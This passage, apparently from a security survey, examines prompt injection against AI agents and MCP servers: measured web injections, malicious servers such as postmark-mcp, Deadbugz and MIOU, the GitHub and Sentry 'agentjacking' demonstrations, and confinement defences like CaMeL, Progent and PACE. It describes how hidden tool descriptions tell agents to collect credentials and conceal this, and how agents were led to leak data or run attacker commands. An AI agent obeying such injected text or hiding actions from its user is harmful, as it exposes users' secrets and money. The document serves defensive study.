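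Website operators had placed 80.6% of these injections on their own sites. Another 17.6% came from people who supplied content such as job advertisements, and 1.8% came from users' comments and similar posts. Most operators didn't seem to be trying to steal from anyone. To study what the injections were for, Khodayari and colleagues added others found through targeted searches of Shodan and Censys, a similar service, for a total of 15,387. An injection can have more than one purpose.

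| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the agent, mostly by making it produce useless text | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Make a bot reveal itself | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the agent's task, for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets or the system prompt | 13 | 10 |

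The first row includes 157 attempts to make an agent run a command, and some of those commands would delete files or a database. So the attacks that most worry agent makers are a small part of the total.

Few of the injections worked when the researchers tried 100 of them on 13 models. Each model had to summarise the page, which it received in four formats. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs with plain text, and in 0.2% to 1.1% with the other formats. Small models followed it most often, in 8% of plain-text runs. The rate for commercial models such as GPT was 0.6% across all formats. Many injections were in technical headers that plain text leaves out, so the rate for instructions that reached a model was probably higher. The models also had no tools, so an injection could affect only the summary.

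Google searched the same archive and reported similar results in April 2026. Most of the injections it described were pranks, advice on how to summarise a page, attempts to promote a business or attempts to keep agents away. A small number were meant to steal data or destroy files, and many of the people who wrote them seemed to be experimenting. Google also searched several versions of the archive and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. It gave no absolute numbers, so the rise could be a handful of pages or thousands.

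### Reports from companies that sell protection

Security companies have also looked for injections in the traffic and websites they monitor. They can find attacks that a public archive misses, but they have a commercial reason to stress the danger because they sell protection against it. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, describes attackers as actively using injections on malicious websites. The group identified 22 techniques and found attempts to trigger payments and leak sensitive information. The report's most detailed example is a page for a fraudulent product, with hidden text meant to get an automated advertisement checker to approve it. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this kind of attack working on a real checker.

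*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani at Forcepoint, another security company, lists ten injections from live websites. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compares that report with Google's and notes that neither team found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. However, Forcepoint's researchers saw the same wording on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools. This evidence is ambiguous because harmless injections spread in the same way. Khodayari and colleagues sorted 95% of their injections into 54 templates, the most common of which is only a request for random numbers.

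There is better evidence that criminals are preparing such tools. *Notes from Underground*, a July 2026 report by Proofpoint, which sells email security, describes sellers on closed forums advertising software for prompt injection, including injection through calendar invitations. Underhill (2026) reports in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that some of these services started at about $150 a month. Underhill adds that several of the techniques were still experimental and that Proofpoint had not established that attackers were using them widely.

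## Reports of real attacks and disclosed weaknesses

Security companies have found several hostile MCP servers in circulation. Their reports show what attackers chose to do to real users, though they can't establish how common such servers are.

### postmark-mcp

Postmark, an email-sending service for companies, publishes the code of its MCP server on GitHub. In September 2025 someone copied that code and published it as postmark-mcp on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software. Koi, the security company that discovered the case, counted fifteen clean versions. The next version added one line that sent a hidden copy of every outgoing email to the package's author. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, also identifies that version as the first harmful one.

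The agent could not have noticed the extra recipient, because the server's code added it after the agent had passed along a correctly addressed message, and the tool appeared to work. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* describes the extra line as an instruction to agents to copy the mail, but in Koi's account the second address never reached the model. A user who checked the arguments before approving the call would have missed it too.

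Koi's estimate of 3,000 to 15,000 stolen emails a day is an extrapolation. It starts from 1,500 downloads a week, assumes that 20% were in use, treats each of those as one organisation, and assumes that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day:

1,500 × 0.2 × (10 to 50) = 3,000 to 15,000

Koi names no victim, and only the download count in its estimate of affected organisations comes from data. That count is doubtful as a weekly rate, because The Hacker News (2025) gives 1,643 as the package's total downloads. Using the total instead would hardly change the estimate, since Koi counted only one week's downloads. The conversion from downloads to organisations is less reliable, because one developer may download a package several times and automated systems download packages too. Anyone who installed a clean version and never updated it also lost nothing.

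Koi also describes a tool that had earned its users' trust over months. But according to Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package*, the package appeared on 15 September and the harmful version two days later. If those dates are right, the clean versions mainly made a new package look established. When Koi contacted the author, he didn't reply but deleted the package from npm. Deleting it didn't protect people who had already installed it.

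### Deadbugz

On the evening of 10 August 2026, one GitHub account submitted 23 pull requests (proposed changes that a project's owners can accept or reject) in 74 minutes to add a hostile MCP server to other people's software projects. According to *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026), a report for the company Pillar Security, the server offered two harmless tools, one to format text and one to summarise it. After a client had made three tool calls, the server changed its tool descriptions and prompt templates to instruct the agent to look for login keys, cloud credentials and other sensitive files, and to hide this from the user.

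In this delayed rug pull, someone who tried each tool once would have seen only the harmless descriptions. Under the July 2026 version of MCP, earlier requests must not change a server's tool list. Deadbugz broke that rule a few weeks later, which shows that such a rule achieves little if clients don't check for violations. None of the frameworks that Shaikh and Montaruli examined would have detected the change. Fogel recommends that clients make such changes visible and ask for approval again.

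Seventeen of the pull requests added the remote server to a project's MCP settings. Four pointed to a hidden script on the developer's computer, though Fogel doesn't explain how the script would have got there. The other two submitted the server to directories or lists. When Fogel reviewed the pull requests, 19 were closed, four were open, and none had been merged through GitHub's usual mechanism.

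Fogel reports no stolen data and no agent that followed the instructions. Pillar Security's researchers sent the server only harmless text, received the altered instructions, and found that these instructions matched the server's public source code. The evidence shows that someone ran a hostile server and tried to spread it, but not that it harmed anyone.

The motive isn't clear either. Fogel calls Deadbugz an active campaign, but the account published the server's code, including the malicious instructions, and linked to a profile on X. A careful criminal would probably have hidden more. The person behind it may have been experimenting, as Google suspected many people who put injections on web pages were doing, but the pull requests would have put strangers at risk whatever the motive.

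### MIOU

In November 2026, the security company Apiiro reported an operation it calls MIOU. According to The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (2026), the operation included two fake MCP servers for Lighter and Aster, cryptocurrency exchanges whose traders earn points towards giveaways. The servers offered a way to check a user's points. To use one of the servers, the user had to copy it from GitHub and add it to an agent such as Claude, Cursor or Cline.

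As soon as the agent started the server, the server began fetching malware in the background. In Apiiro's test on a Windows computer, the malware arrived after about 18 seconds, before the agent had called any tool, so asking the user to approve tool calls would have been too late. One malicious program stole browser data and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets. Another watched the clipboard, and when the user copied a cryptocurrency address, replaced it with one of the attackers' 23 addresses.

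Those 23 addresses had received about $49,900 since February, valued at mid-November prices and excluding transfers between the attackers' own wallets. This is the best evidence of profit in any of the three cases, but it doesn't show how much of the money, if any, came from the MCP servers. ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026) notes that MIOU had 36 live repositories (project pages on GitHub) when Apiiro reported it. Only two held MCP servers, and the others included trading bots and wallet tools.

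The victims' losses could also be higher than $49,900, because that figure excludes whatever the attackers gained from stolen passwords and wallets. Apiiro found three more wallets that were emptied within minutes of receiving just enough money to cover transaction fees, which it took as a sign that the attackers held the keys. It did not publish a count of victims.

The attackers also faked the signs of popularity that developers look for. Of 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories Apiiro measured, 1,222 looked as if someone had created them in batches. A bot made nearly all the code changes, so the projects seemed active. A MIOU repository came first in 18 of 54 GitHub searches that a developer might plausibly run. Most of the people Song and colleagues interviewed said that ratings and platforms' assurances made them more trusting, and MIOU shows that an attacker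 can easily fake some of these signals. GitHub had removed 17 repositories by 26 November, but the attackers were still adding new ones two days later.

### Malicious code and malicious text

Of the three cases, only Deadbugz relied on misleading the model. In the other two, the server's own code did the damage, so a model that ignored every injected instruction wouldn't have protected the user. Island, another security company, distinguishes the code that outside software can run from the instructions it can pass to a model. Most tools for checking software examine only the code.

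Other reports also describe mostly malicious code:

- Straiker's *SmartLoader Clones Oura Ring MCP to Deploy Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes a copied server for health data from the Oura smart ring. It got into MCP registries and delivered malware that stole passwords and other credentials.
- Island found about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories in an operation it calls FakeGit. More than 800 of them posed as MCP servers or as AI skills, which are packaged instructions for agents.
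- OSV's *MAL-2026-5479* (2026) records a package whose name imitated that of the official MCP server for GitHub. It sent details of the user's computer to an outsider as soon as the user installed it.

The first two may not be independent, because both delivered a program called SmartLoader. FakeGit's total of more than 14 million downloads covers the whole operation, so it is weak evidence of how many people installed a fake MCP server.

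Most of the experiments described earlier measured how often a model obeys hostile text, so they can't measure attacks such as postmark-mcp, which would work equally well with any model. For someone choosing a local server today, checking who wrote it and limiting what it can reach would address more of the reported harm than switching to a more resistant model. But a sandbox wouldn't have stopped postmark-mcp, because the server needed to send email to do its job.

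Attackers have good reasons to prefer code, since it doesn't depend on a model's cooperation and they can reuse it with other kinds of bait, as MIOU's operators did with trading bots. But code on a remote server can only misuse what the agent sends it. To get the bookkeeper's mail, whoever runs the supplier's server has to persuade the agent to send it. A stranger who can write a comment but controls no server also has to rely on text. The experiments therefore cover attacks that ordinary malware protection would miss, even if few people have reported them so far.

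### What the reports may miss

Malicious code is easier to find than malicious text. Koi's software flagged postmark-mcp because a new version behaved differently from the old ones, and anyone with a copy of the package could confirm the change. With a remote server, researchers may have no package to examine, and the server can send hostile text only to certain users or only after several calls. An agent that follows this text acts with its user's permission, so its actions look authorised in the computer's records.

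False data would be even harder to recognise as an attack. If a server gave the bookkeeper's agent an invoice with the wrong account number, the firm would discover a missing payment but might blame the supplier, a fraudulent email or a typing mistake. Rostamzadeh and colleagues found that altering values worked far better than trying to make agents seek out secrets, so the attacks that succeed most often may be the ones people are least likely to report.

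Some malicious text has turned up outside MCP servers. The security engineer Marc David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, reports that in October 2026 the company Forever Security found a file of instructions for AI coding agents in a customer's downloads folder. The file directed the agent to install a known malicious package. Forever Security stopped the agent before any code ran, but couldn't determine how the file had got there. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites figures from the security company Check Point, whose detections of prompt injection in outside content rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of all prompts it observed. These detections include failed attacks, so they don't measure harm.

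Most of these reports come from companies that sell protection, which gives them reason to look for attacks and to make the attacks sound alarming. Koi's account of postmark-mcp, for instance, ends by recommending Koi's own product. Victims have less reason to publish, and many may never learn what happened.

The German web host Mittwald ran an MCP server that let customers' AI assistants manage their hosting accounts. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) reports that an attacker used a flaw in the server to steal the session tokens that kept customers logged in, and compromised 56 customer projects. Mittwald could publish that number because the victims were its own customers, but when the server itself is hostile, the attacker may be the only person with a full record of its clients.

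### Demonstrations with GitHub's MCP server

Researchers have also shown that strangers can attack agents through legitimate servers run by well-known companies. These demonstrations establish that such attacks are possible, but not that criminals use them.

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack through GitHub's official MCP server, which lets an agent work with a user's code repositories. The researchers put hostile text in an issue, a report that anyone can open on a public repository. An agent that read the issue then fetched data from the user's private repositories. According to Herkos' *Exfil through an approved tool*, the agent published this data in a public pull request.

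The server worked as designed and was not itself hostile. It passed on the stranger's text and carried out requests that the user's account was allowed to make.

DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that Invariant Labs regarded the vulnerability as an architectural problem, not a bug in GitHub's code. Developers could prevent the leak by checking each action before approving it, but the researchers suspected that many people choose "always allow". Herkos points out that a list of permitted tools wouldn't have helped either, because the user had approved every tool the agent used.

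Herkos found no direct reply from GitHub to the disclosure, but the company later added protections against this kind of attack. In August 2025, it announced that its server would scan tool calls involving public repositories for secrets such as access tokens (GitHub, 2025). This blocks one of the most damaging kinds of leak, but a confidential document that contains no token could still be leaked.

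In December, GitHub (2025) turned on filtering of suspicious content by default and introduced an optional lockdown mode. In this mode, the server shows an agent items from public repositories only if they come from people with permission to change the code. Unlike a filter, lockdown mode doesn't have to recognise an attack, so a stranger can't get an issue past it by rewording it. However, the agent can no longer help with bug reports from the public, which are often the reason for having an issue page. Hostile text would also still reach the agent if a trusted contributor copied it into an issue.

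The same pattern appeared in another GitHub product a year later. mcp.directory's *GitLost* describes a demonstration that Noma Security published in July 2026. In it, a public issue caused GitHub's Agentic Workflows, an early version of a service that runs agents automatically, to leak the contents of private repositories. The attacker needed no login to the victim's organisation, and an MCP server again released the data.

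### Agentjacking

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from software for developers. Websites that use it include a public key in their code, which lets any visitor's browser send Sentry a report. In June 2026, Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* described how an attacker could use such a key to send a false report, a technique the company calls "agentjacking".

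The false report contains a supposed solution with a command to run. When a developer asks a coding agent to fix the latest errors, the agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP server. It may then run the command, which downloads and starts the attacker's program with the developer's permissions. Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, explains that formatting in the report makes the attacker's text look like Sentry's own guidance. Tenet presents this as a new class of attack, but like the GitHub demonstration, it relies on an honest server delivering a stranger's instructions. The consequences are worse here because the agent runs the attacker's program.

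Tenet published three main figures, which measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 2,388 organisations | Those with a public key that accepts false reports | How many let an agent read the reports and run commands |
| More than 100 agents | Those that acted on a planted report | How many agents read one and did nothing |
| 85% success rate | Attempts in controlled tests | How often it would work in ordinary use |

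News reports disagree about which agents the 85% rate covers. Muncaster applies it to the most popular agents, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, while Forkast applies it to Claude Code alone. Muncaster also reports that agents ran the command even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data. Such a warning is of limited use if the model mistakes the text for Sentry's own advice.

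Tenet's tests also reached AI assistants at more than 100 outside organisations, which ran a test package that Tenet controlled, according to Hackread's *Agentjacking*. This was more realistic than a simulation because the agents were using their owners' settings and tools. VPN Central's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code* reports that, according to Tenet, the tests stole no secrets. It is unclear whether any criminal has used the technique, according to CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack*.

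Tenet told Sentry about the problem on 3 June, six days before publishing. According to The Next Web's *Agentjacking*, Sentry acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its root cause, calling it "technically not defensible". It added a filter for one piece of text from the demonstration, which an attacker could presumably avoid by changing the wording. Forkast attributes the account of Sentry's position to Tenet, so the account may omit some of Sentry's reasoning.

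Sentry's argument has merit, because a service that accepts error reports from any browser can't verify which are genuine, and an error message can contain almost any text. But Sentry could probably make it harder for attackers to pass off their text as its own. Its server could remove formatting from reports, much as websites encode their users' text, or mark which words came from outside. An agent might still obey a command labelled as external, but it would have less reason to treat the command as Sentry's.

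Tenet argues that the only place left to stop the attack is the agent itself, at the moment it acts. It released a free tool to harden Cursor and Claude Code, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the launch of its commercial product eight days after the disclosure. This commercial interest doesn't invalidate the demonstration, but it is a reason for caution about Tenet's claim that nothing else catches the attack.

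In a follow-up that SecurityWeek reported in August, Tenet added Sentry's own AI agent, Seer, to the chain. Seer studies errors and proposes fixes. It read a false report and proposed the attacker's fix as its own, and a coding agent that trusted Seer then ran the attacker's code. A label saying that the original report came from a stranger would help here only if Seer passed it on with the fix.

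Tenet also found a flaw in Claude Desktop that could send a user's data to a remote server. Anthropic fixed it without issuing a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, so counts of agent weaknesses based on that catalogue will omit it.

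## Capability confinement as a limit on what a misled agent can do

Some defences are built on the assumption that a hostile reply will eventually mislead the model, and are meant to limit what the agent can do afterwards. They give the agent only the permissions its task needs, and ordinary software outside the model enforces those limits. Several of these designs come with proofs, but the proofs depend on assumptions that a hostile server can sometimes violate.

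### Why a model may always be misled

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that a model couldn't protect itself even if it could separate instructions from data. In one of their examples, an email asks for a travel refund and states that the head of department has approved it. The email contains no suspicious command. The agent should act if the approval is real, but it can't tell from the text whether it is.

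Their proof compares two situations in which the agent has exactly the same information. In one, the action is appropriate. In the other, an attacker has created the same appearance and the action is harmful. The agent can't tell them apart, so it acts with the same probability p in both, and

P(carries out the attack) + P(blocks the legitimate action) = p + (1 − p) = 1.

Making the agent more cautious lowers p, which prevents more attacks but blocks more legitimate work. At least one of the two errors, allowing an attack or blocking legitimate work, always has a probability of 1/2 or more.

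The proof assumes that such a pair of situations exists, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't claim to prove for every agent. They also accept that an agent can get more evidence by verifying the sender's identity, checking records or asking the user. If a trusted check can tell the two situations apart, the proof no longer applies to them. They answer that attackers can keep inventing new contexts, while each check covers only some of them. This is a plausible prediction about autonomous agents, but it is weaker than the theorem.

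Another experiment tested how easily false context persuades a model. An email assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no permission from its user to send anything. A second copy of the model wrote emails designed to make the assistant reply, and revised them after each failure. This worked in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unrevised emails. The most common trick was to quote an earlier message in which the user supposedly gave permission. The assistant's instructions told it not to ask the user before sending, which ruled out one of the best defences. A mail program could also have checked whether the user had ever sent the quoted message.

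In another test, the user had authorised one request in an email thread but not a second, which was to contact an outsider. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of cases. The rate fell to 12% when its instructions said that outside communication needed the user's approval. Software that controls outgoing mail could enforce the same rule every time.

The proof applies to that software too, because a program with no more information than the model faces the same trade-off. But the program's rule doesn't change with the text the model has read, and its designer can choose which error to risk for each kind of action. A firm might let its agent look up prices freely but have the software refuse any payment it can't verify. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, 2026) compare the model to a computer user whom an attacker may fool. They want the software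 that runs an agent to stay secure whatever the model does, just as an operating system should stay secure whatever its user does.

### Permissions that can only shrink

A program has ambient authority if it can use all the permissions of the person running it without specifying which one an action relies on. If the bookkeeper's agent is logged in to the firm's bank, any payment it requests will go through, even if a stranger's text prompted the request. The opposite principle, least privilege, is that a program should have only the permissions its task requires.

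Capabilities, as Hardy uses the term, are tokens that name a resource and carry permission to use it. They are one way to apply least privilege. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) adds that they must be unforgeable. Operating systems such as KeyKOS and EROS used capabilities long before AI agents existed, and *AgenticOS* (2026) proposes building them into the system an agent runs on.

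The holder of a capability can pass on a weaker version but not a stronger one. This is attenuation, which *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) writes as

Cap(child) ⊆ Cap(parent).

An agent that may spend €2,000 can let a second agent spend €500, but not €5,000. However many times agents delegate this way, none gets more authority than the first agent had. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves this for delegations that can also add conditions, provided that a checkpoint verifies every step. It cites a system that checked 5,400 chains of delegation in about 0.22 milliseconds per step, so speed is unlikely to be an obstacle.

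For payments, *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) proposes tokens that specify a purpose and a spending budget, both of which the receiving service can check before it acts. Attenuation keeps authority from growing, but it can't correct an overly broad original grant.

### Two models, one of them in quarantine

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant into a privileged model and a quarantined one. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between them. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the assistant works as follows:

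1. The privileged model requests the email. The controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1 and tells the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2.
3. The privileged model asks the controller to display $VAR2, and the controller shows the summary to the user.

An injection in the email can corrupt the summary, but it can't make the privileged model call another tool. The controller may pass the quarantined model's output to the privileged model only if it can verify that output, for example by checking that it matches one of a fixed set of categories.

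Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It makes software harder to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model would undo the protection. The displayed summary could also persuade the user to copy private data to a hostile site.

Researchers at Google DeepMind later pointed out another flaw. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, so an injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the planned steps but sends the document to the attacker. The bookkeeper's agent could pay the wrong account in the same way.

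### How CaMeL works

The Google DeepMind researchers addressed this flaw with CaMeL, which they introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* in 2025. As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains, the privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of the language Python. For the bookkeeper's request, a simplified program might be:

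```
invoice = get_invoice(customer="C-104", month="May")
bill = quarantined_model("Find the account and amount", invoice)
pay(account=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

The privileged model writes this plan before anyone fetches the invoice. A purpose-built interpreter then runs the plan, tagging each value with where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, although in the older sense a capability is a permission that a program holds. The account number comes from the invoice, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted too.

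The interpreter checks a security policy before each tool call. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), policies are Python functions that run at call time because some of the relevant facts aren't known earlier. A payment policy might allow known accounts and ask the user about any others. Here the bookkeeper would have to approve an account number that came only from the invoice.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026), co-written by someone who also worked on CaMeL, states CaMeL's guarantee in two parts. First, the agent makes only the tool calls that its plan allows. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the plan runs, but can't add a new one. Second, every call must satisfy the policy. The guarantee holds only if the interpreter works correctly, the metadata is accurate and the policy forbids the harmful calls.

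The plan must also come entirely from trusted information, so both the user's request and the tool descriptions must be trustworthy. This is a serious limitation with MCP, where a hostile server writes its own descriptions. If the host shows them to the privileged model, a poisoned description can shape the plan before the interpreter runs anything. The policy still applies, but the fixed plan no longer protects the user. A host could reduce this risk by giving the model only reviewed descriptions and rejecting later changes to them.

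The guarantee can also fail when one agent passes work to another. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, three agents each ran CaMeL. One fetched job applicants' details from a database that contained an injection. A coordinating agent summarized the details in a request to a third agent, whose job was to send messages. The third agent treated the whole request, including the injected text, as its user's words and emailed the data to an outsider. In a larger test, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent. None succeeded when the agents passed untrusted data through a separate channel. The researchers had set no policies, so these figures measure only the effect of the fixed plans.

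CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark, but others have found higher attack success rates and substantially fewer completed tasks. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested it on AgentDojo with three models and reported the most successful group of attacks for each. With GPT-5.6-luna, CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 36.1% and the share of tasks completed from 73.8% to 57.0%. With the smaller Qwen-3.8-27B, it reduced the attack success rate from 48% to 0.3% and the share of tasks completed from 62.6% to 35.1%. The attack success rates may differ because of the choice of attacks, models or policies, so no single figure describes CaMeL in general.

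### Later designs

CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent around its interpreter. Several later designs keep the usual loop of model and tools and check each tool call as it happens.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, use rules about tool names and arguments. A rule might allow Slack messages to Alice and nobody else, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first set of rules from the user's request and the list of tools, then proposes changes as the agent learns more. A solver, which is a program that decides logical questions exactly, compares the calls allowed by the old rules P and the new rules P′. If

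A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

the change only removes permissions and takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval. An injection that fools the rule-writing model therefore can't silently give the agent new powers.

In tests with the older model GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. But Shi and colleagues had set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The result therefore shows that the model wrote good rules, but is little evidence for the solver's guarantee, which applies only between approvals. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and every expansion. Only 6% of changes were expansions, so a user would have few to review.

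Progent also relies on honest tool descriptions when it writes its first rules. In tests by Li and colleagues on MCPTox, the earlier benchmark of poisoned descriptions, it reduced the attack success rate on GPT-5.6-luna from 86.9% only to 46.4%, and refusals rose from 28% to 78%.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, address a different weakness, in which each call is permitted but the combination is harmful. For example, an agent may read a salary spreadsheet, summarise it and send email, yet it shouldn't email the summary. ChainCaps gives each value x a budget B(x), the set of places it may still go. If a tool t combines several values into a result y, then

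B(y) = Pass(t) ∩ B(x₁) ∩ … ∩ B(xₖ),

where Pass(t) is the most that the tool's manifest, a description of its permitted effects, allows for its output. If the salaries may only appear on the user's screen, a summary that mixes them with public news may only appear there too. Jiang and colleagues prove that combining values can't restore a permission that one of them lacked, unless someone approves an exception.

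ChainCaps runs as a proxy, a program between the agent and its MCP servers. In 82 tasks with five models, it reduced attack success rates from 25–68% to 0–4.8%, and agents still completed at least 96% of the harmless tasks. But on a harder set of harmless tasks, ChainCaps wrongly blocked 45%, or 20% when it was reset for each task. The proxy can't detect which words in the context influenced the model, so it has to restrict everything that might have.

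Jiang and colleagues say that ChainCaps doesn't protect against compromised tool servers. A hostile server can hide what its tool does or declare a Pass(t) that allows too much, so someone other than the server's author should write or review the manifest. The server may also need a sandbox.

PACE, which Li and colleagues built, checks a tool call just before it runs, when the exact arguments are known. One check looks for paths by which untrusted or protected data could reach a harmful action. Another compares the call's effects with what the user authorised, including the purpose, the resource and the budget. PACE derives that authorisation only from the user's authenticated request, so a tool description can't expand it.

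Li and colleagues also prove a limit on vetting. Suppose two tools have the same code but different written instructions, and only one set of instructions leads a model to leak data. If a reviewer's evidence is the same for both, no reliable review can exempt either tool from runtime checks.

The strongest proofs apply to a certified version of PACE, but every experiment used a more permissive one. The permissive version can restore a call that the path check blocked if the user's authority covers it, but the proof about data paths then no longer applies to that call. It allows this because the path check alone sharply reduces the number of tasks agents complete. In one comparison on AgentDojo, agents completed 76.8% of tasks without a defence, 13.6% with the path check alone and 64.6% with the authority check alone. Both checks stopped every attack in that comparison. Across eight benchmarks,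 the permissive version had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons and tied for lowest in 14.

| Design | What it limits | What a hostile server could undermine |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | The sequence of calls and the data in them | The plan, if the planner reads the server's descriptions |
| Progent | Tool names and arguments | The first set of rules, if their author reads those descriptions |
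| ChainCaps | Where each piece of data may go | The manifest, if it comes from the server |
| PACE | The effects of each call | The list of effects, if the tool does something it doesn't declare |

### Why a local server needs its own sandbox

All four designs control the agent's tool calls. But a local MCP server is a separate program, and its code can act without a tool call, as the fake servers in the MIOU case did.

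The operating system has to confine a server that runs on the user's computer. It can limit the server to one folder instead of the whole disk, block access to stored passwords, and allow connections only to the addresses the server needs. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) lists the usual tools for isolating agents, such as containers and microVMs (small virtual computers). These tools can also isolate a server.

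A sandbox around the agent doesn't necessarily cover its servers. *Parallax* (2026) describes a system that runs the model's conversation in a process without file access, while a separate engine checks and executes the model's tool calls. This separation limits what a misled agent can do, but any local server the engine starts still needs its own limits. Pirch and colleagues found that the sandbox in IronClaw, an agent designed for security, covered tools the agent called directly but not those it called through an MCP server.

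Pirch and colleagues tried 16 attacks on four agents. OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, failed against all of them. IronClaw failed against seven of the 12 that applied to it. NemoClaw, which runs all of OpenClaw inside a sandbox, blocked four of the five attacks on files, settings and credentials. But its sandbox didn't separate users, and an attacker could still retrieve another user's secret. None of the four agents prevented that attack.

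### The invoice under a narrow payment permission

*ToolFence* (2026) defines a capability as a combination of a tool, an effect, permitted arguments and a budget. It is partly a response to attacks that use a permitted tool but change an important argument, such as the account number in a payment. For an invoice that is usually about €1,800, the bookkeeper's host could issue this permission:

pay(account = supplier's account on file, amount ≤ €2,000, uses = 1, expires = 31 May)

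| What the hostile reply tries to cause | Result |
|---|---|
| A payment to a different account | Refused |
| A second payment | Refused, because the permission is used up |
| A payment of €50,000 | Refused |
| A payment of €1,950 when the firm owes €1,800 | Paid to the real supplier |
| A leak of the bookkeeper's mail | Not covered by this permission |

If the agent can pay only the supplier's account, any overpayment goes to a known company that can refund it, and an outsider who has taken over the supplier's server gains nothing. The host must take the account number from the firm's own records, because the attacker could put a different one on the invoice.

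Protecting the mail requires a separate limit. The agent could run this task without access to mail, or the host could allow only a customer number and a month in the agent's requests to the supplier.

The permission also blocks a legitimate payment if the supplier has changed banks. This is the dilemma in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's proof, since an honest notice of new bank details can look identical to a fraudulent one. Calling a number the firm already has would show whether the notice is real. A new supplier has no account on file, so the bookkeeper has to confirm the first payment. *CapLite* (2026) includes a similar step, in which the user confirms an important argument if it appears only in a tool result.

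### Who writes the policy

CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users have to write and maintain its policies. Willison finds this worrying, and admits he has not fully mastered Amazon's permission system after two decades of work in application security.

ChainCaps gives the clearest evidence that the quality of the rules matters. In one test, it blocked every attack and let agents finish all the harmless tasks when experts wrote the manifests. With naive manifests, it blocked 27.3% of attacks and agents finished only half the harmless tasks. A checklist raised the block rate to 90.9%, so much of the gap may be fixable without experts.

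Progent has a model write the rules instead. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results could lead the model to loosen the rules when it updates them. Progent's solver now flags any change that would loosen the rules, but someone still has to decide whether to approve it. Nearly half the people Song and colleagues interviewed had stopped reading approval requests closely, so these requests are most useful when they are rare and show exactly what would change.

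### When the plan depends on the reply

A fixed plan works best when the user's request determines all the steps. In *The Framing Gap* (2026), a simple division between a planner and a reader stopped all 100 leaks in the main test, and the agent still produced a useful summary in nine of ten harmless runs. The task was to summarise a web page, so nothing on the page could require a different plan.

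In many tasks, an agent can't know which tools it needs until it has read some of the data. In Progent's main example, a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's email says, and the email contains a to-do list. Progent asks for approval once the agent has read the list. CaMeL would need a plan that already allowed for the possible tasks. This may partly explain CaMeL's results on another benchmark, AgentDyn, where Li and colleagues found that it completed no tasks with two of the three models and 3.75% with the third. The same models completed between 63% and 75% without a defence.

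Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make a related objection to strict isolation. If outside text can never influence an action, an agent must ignore a genuine approval as well as a forged one. The user can supply the missing permission, but this makes the agent less independent.

Small models may be unable to write the program that CaMeL requires. *CapLite* reports one test, without any attack, in which Qwen3-1.7B made 30 model calls and never ran a tool.

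### Harm within the permissions

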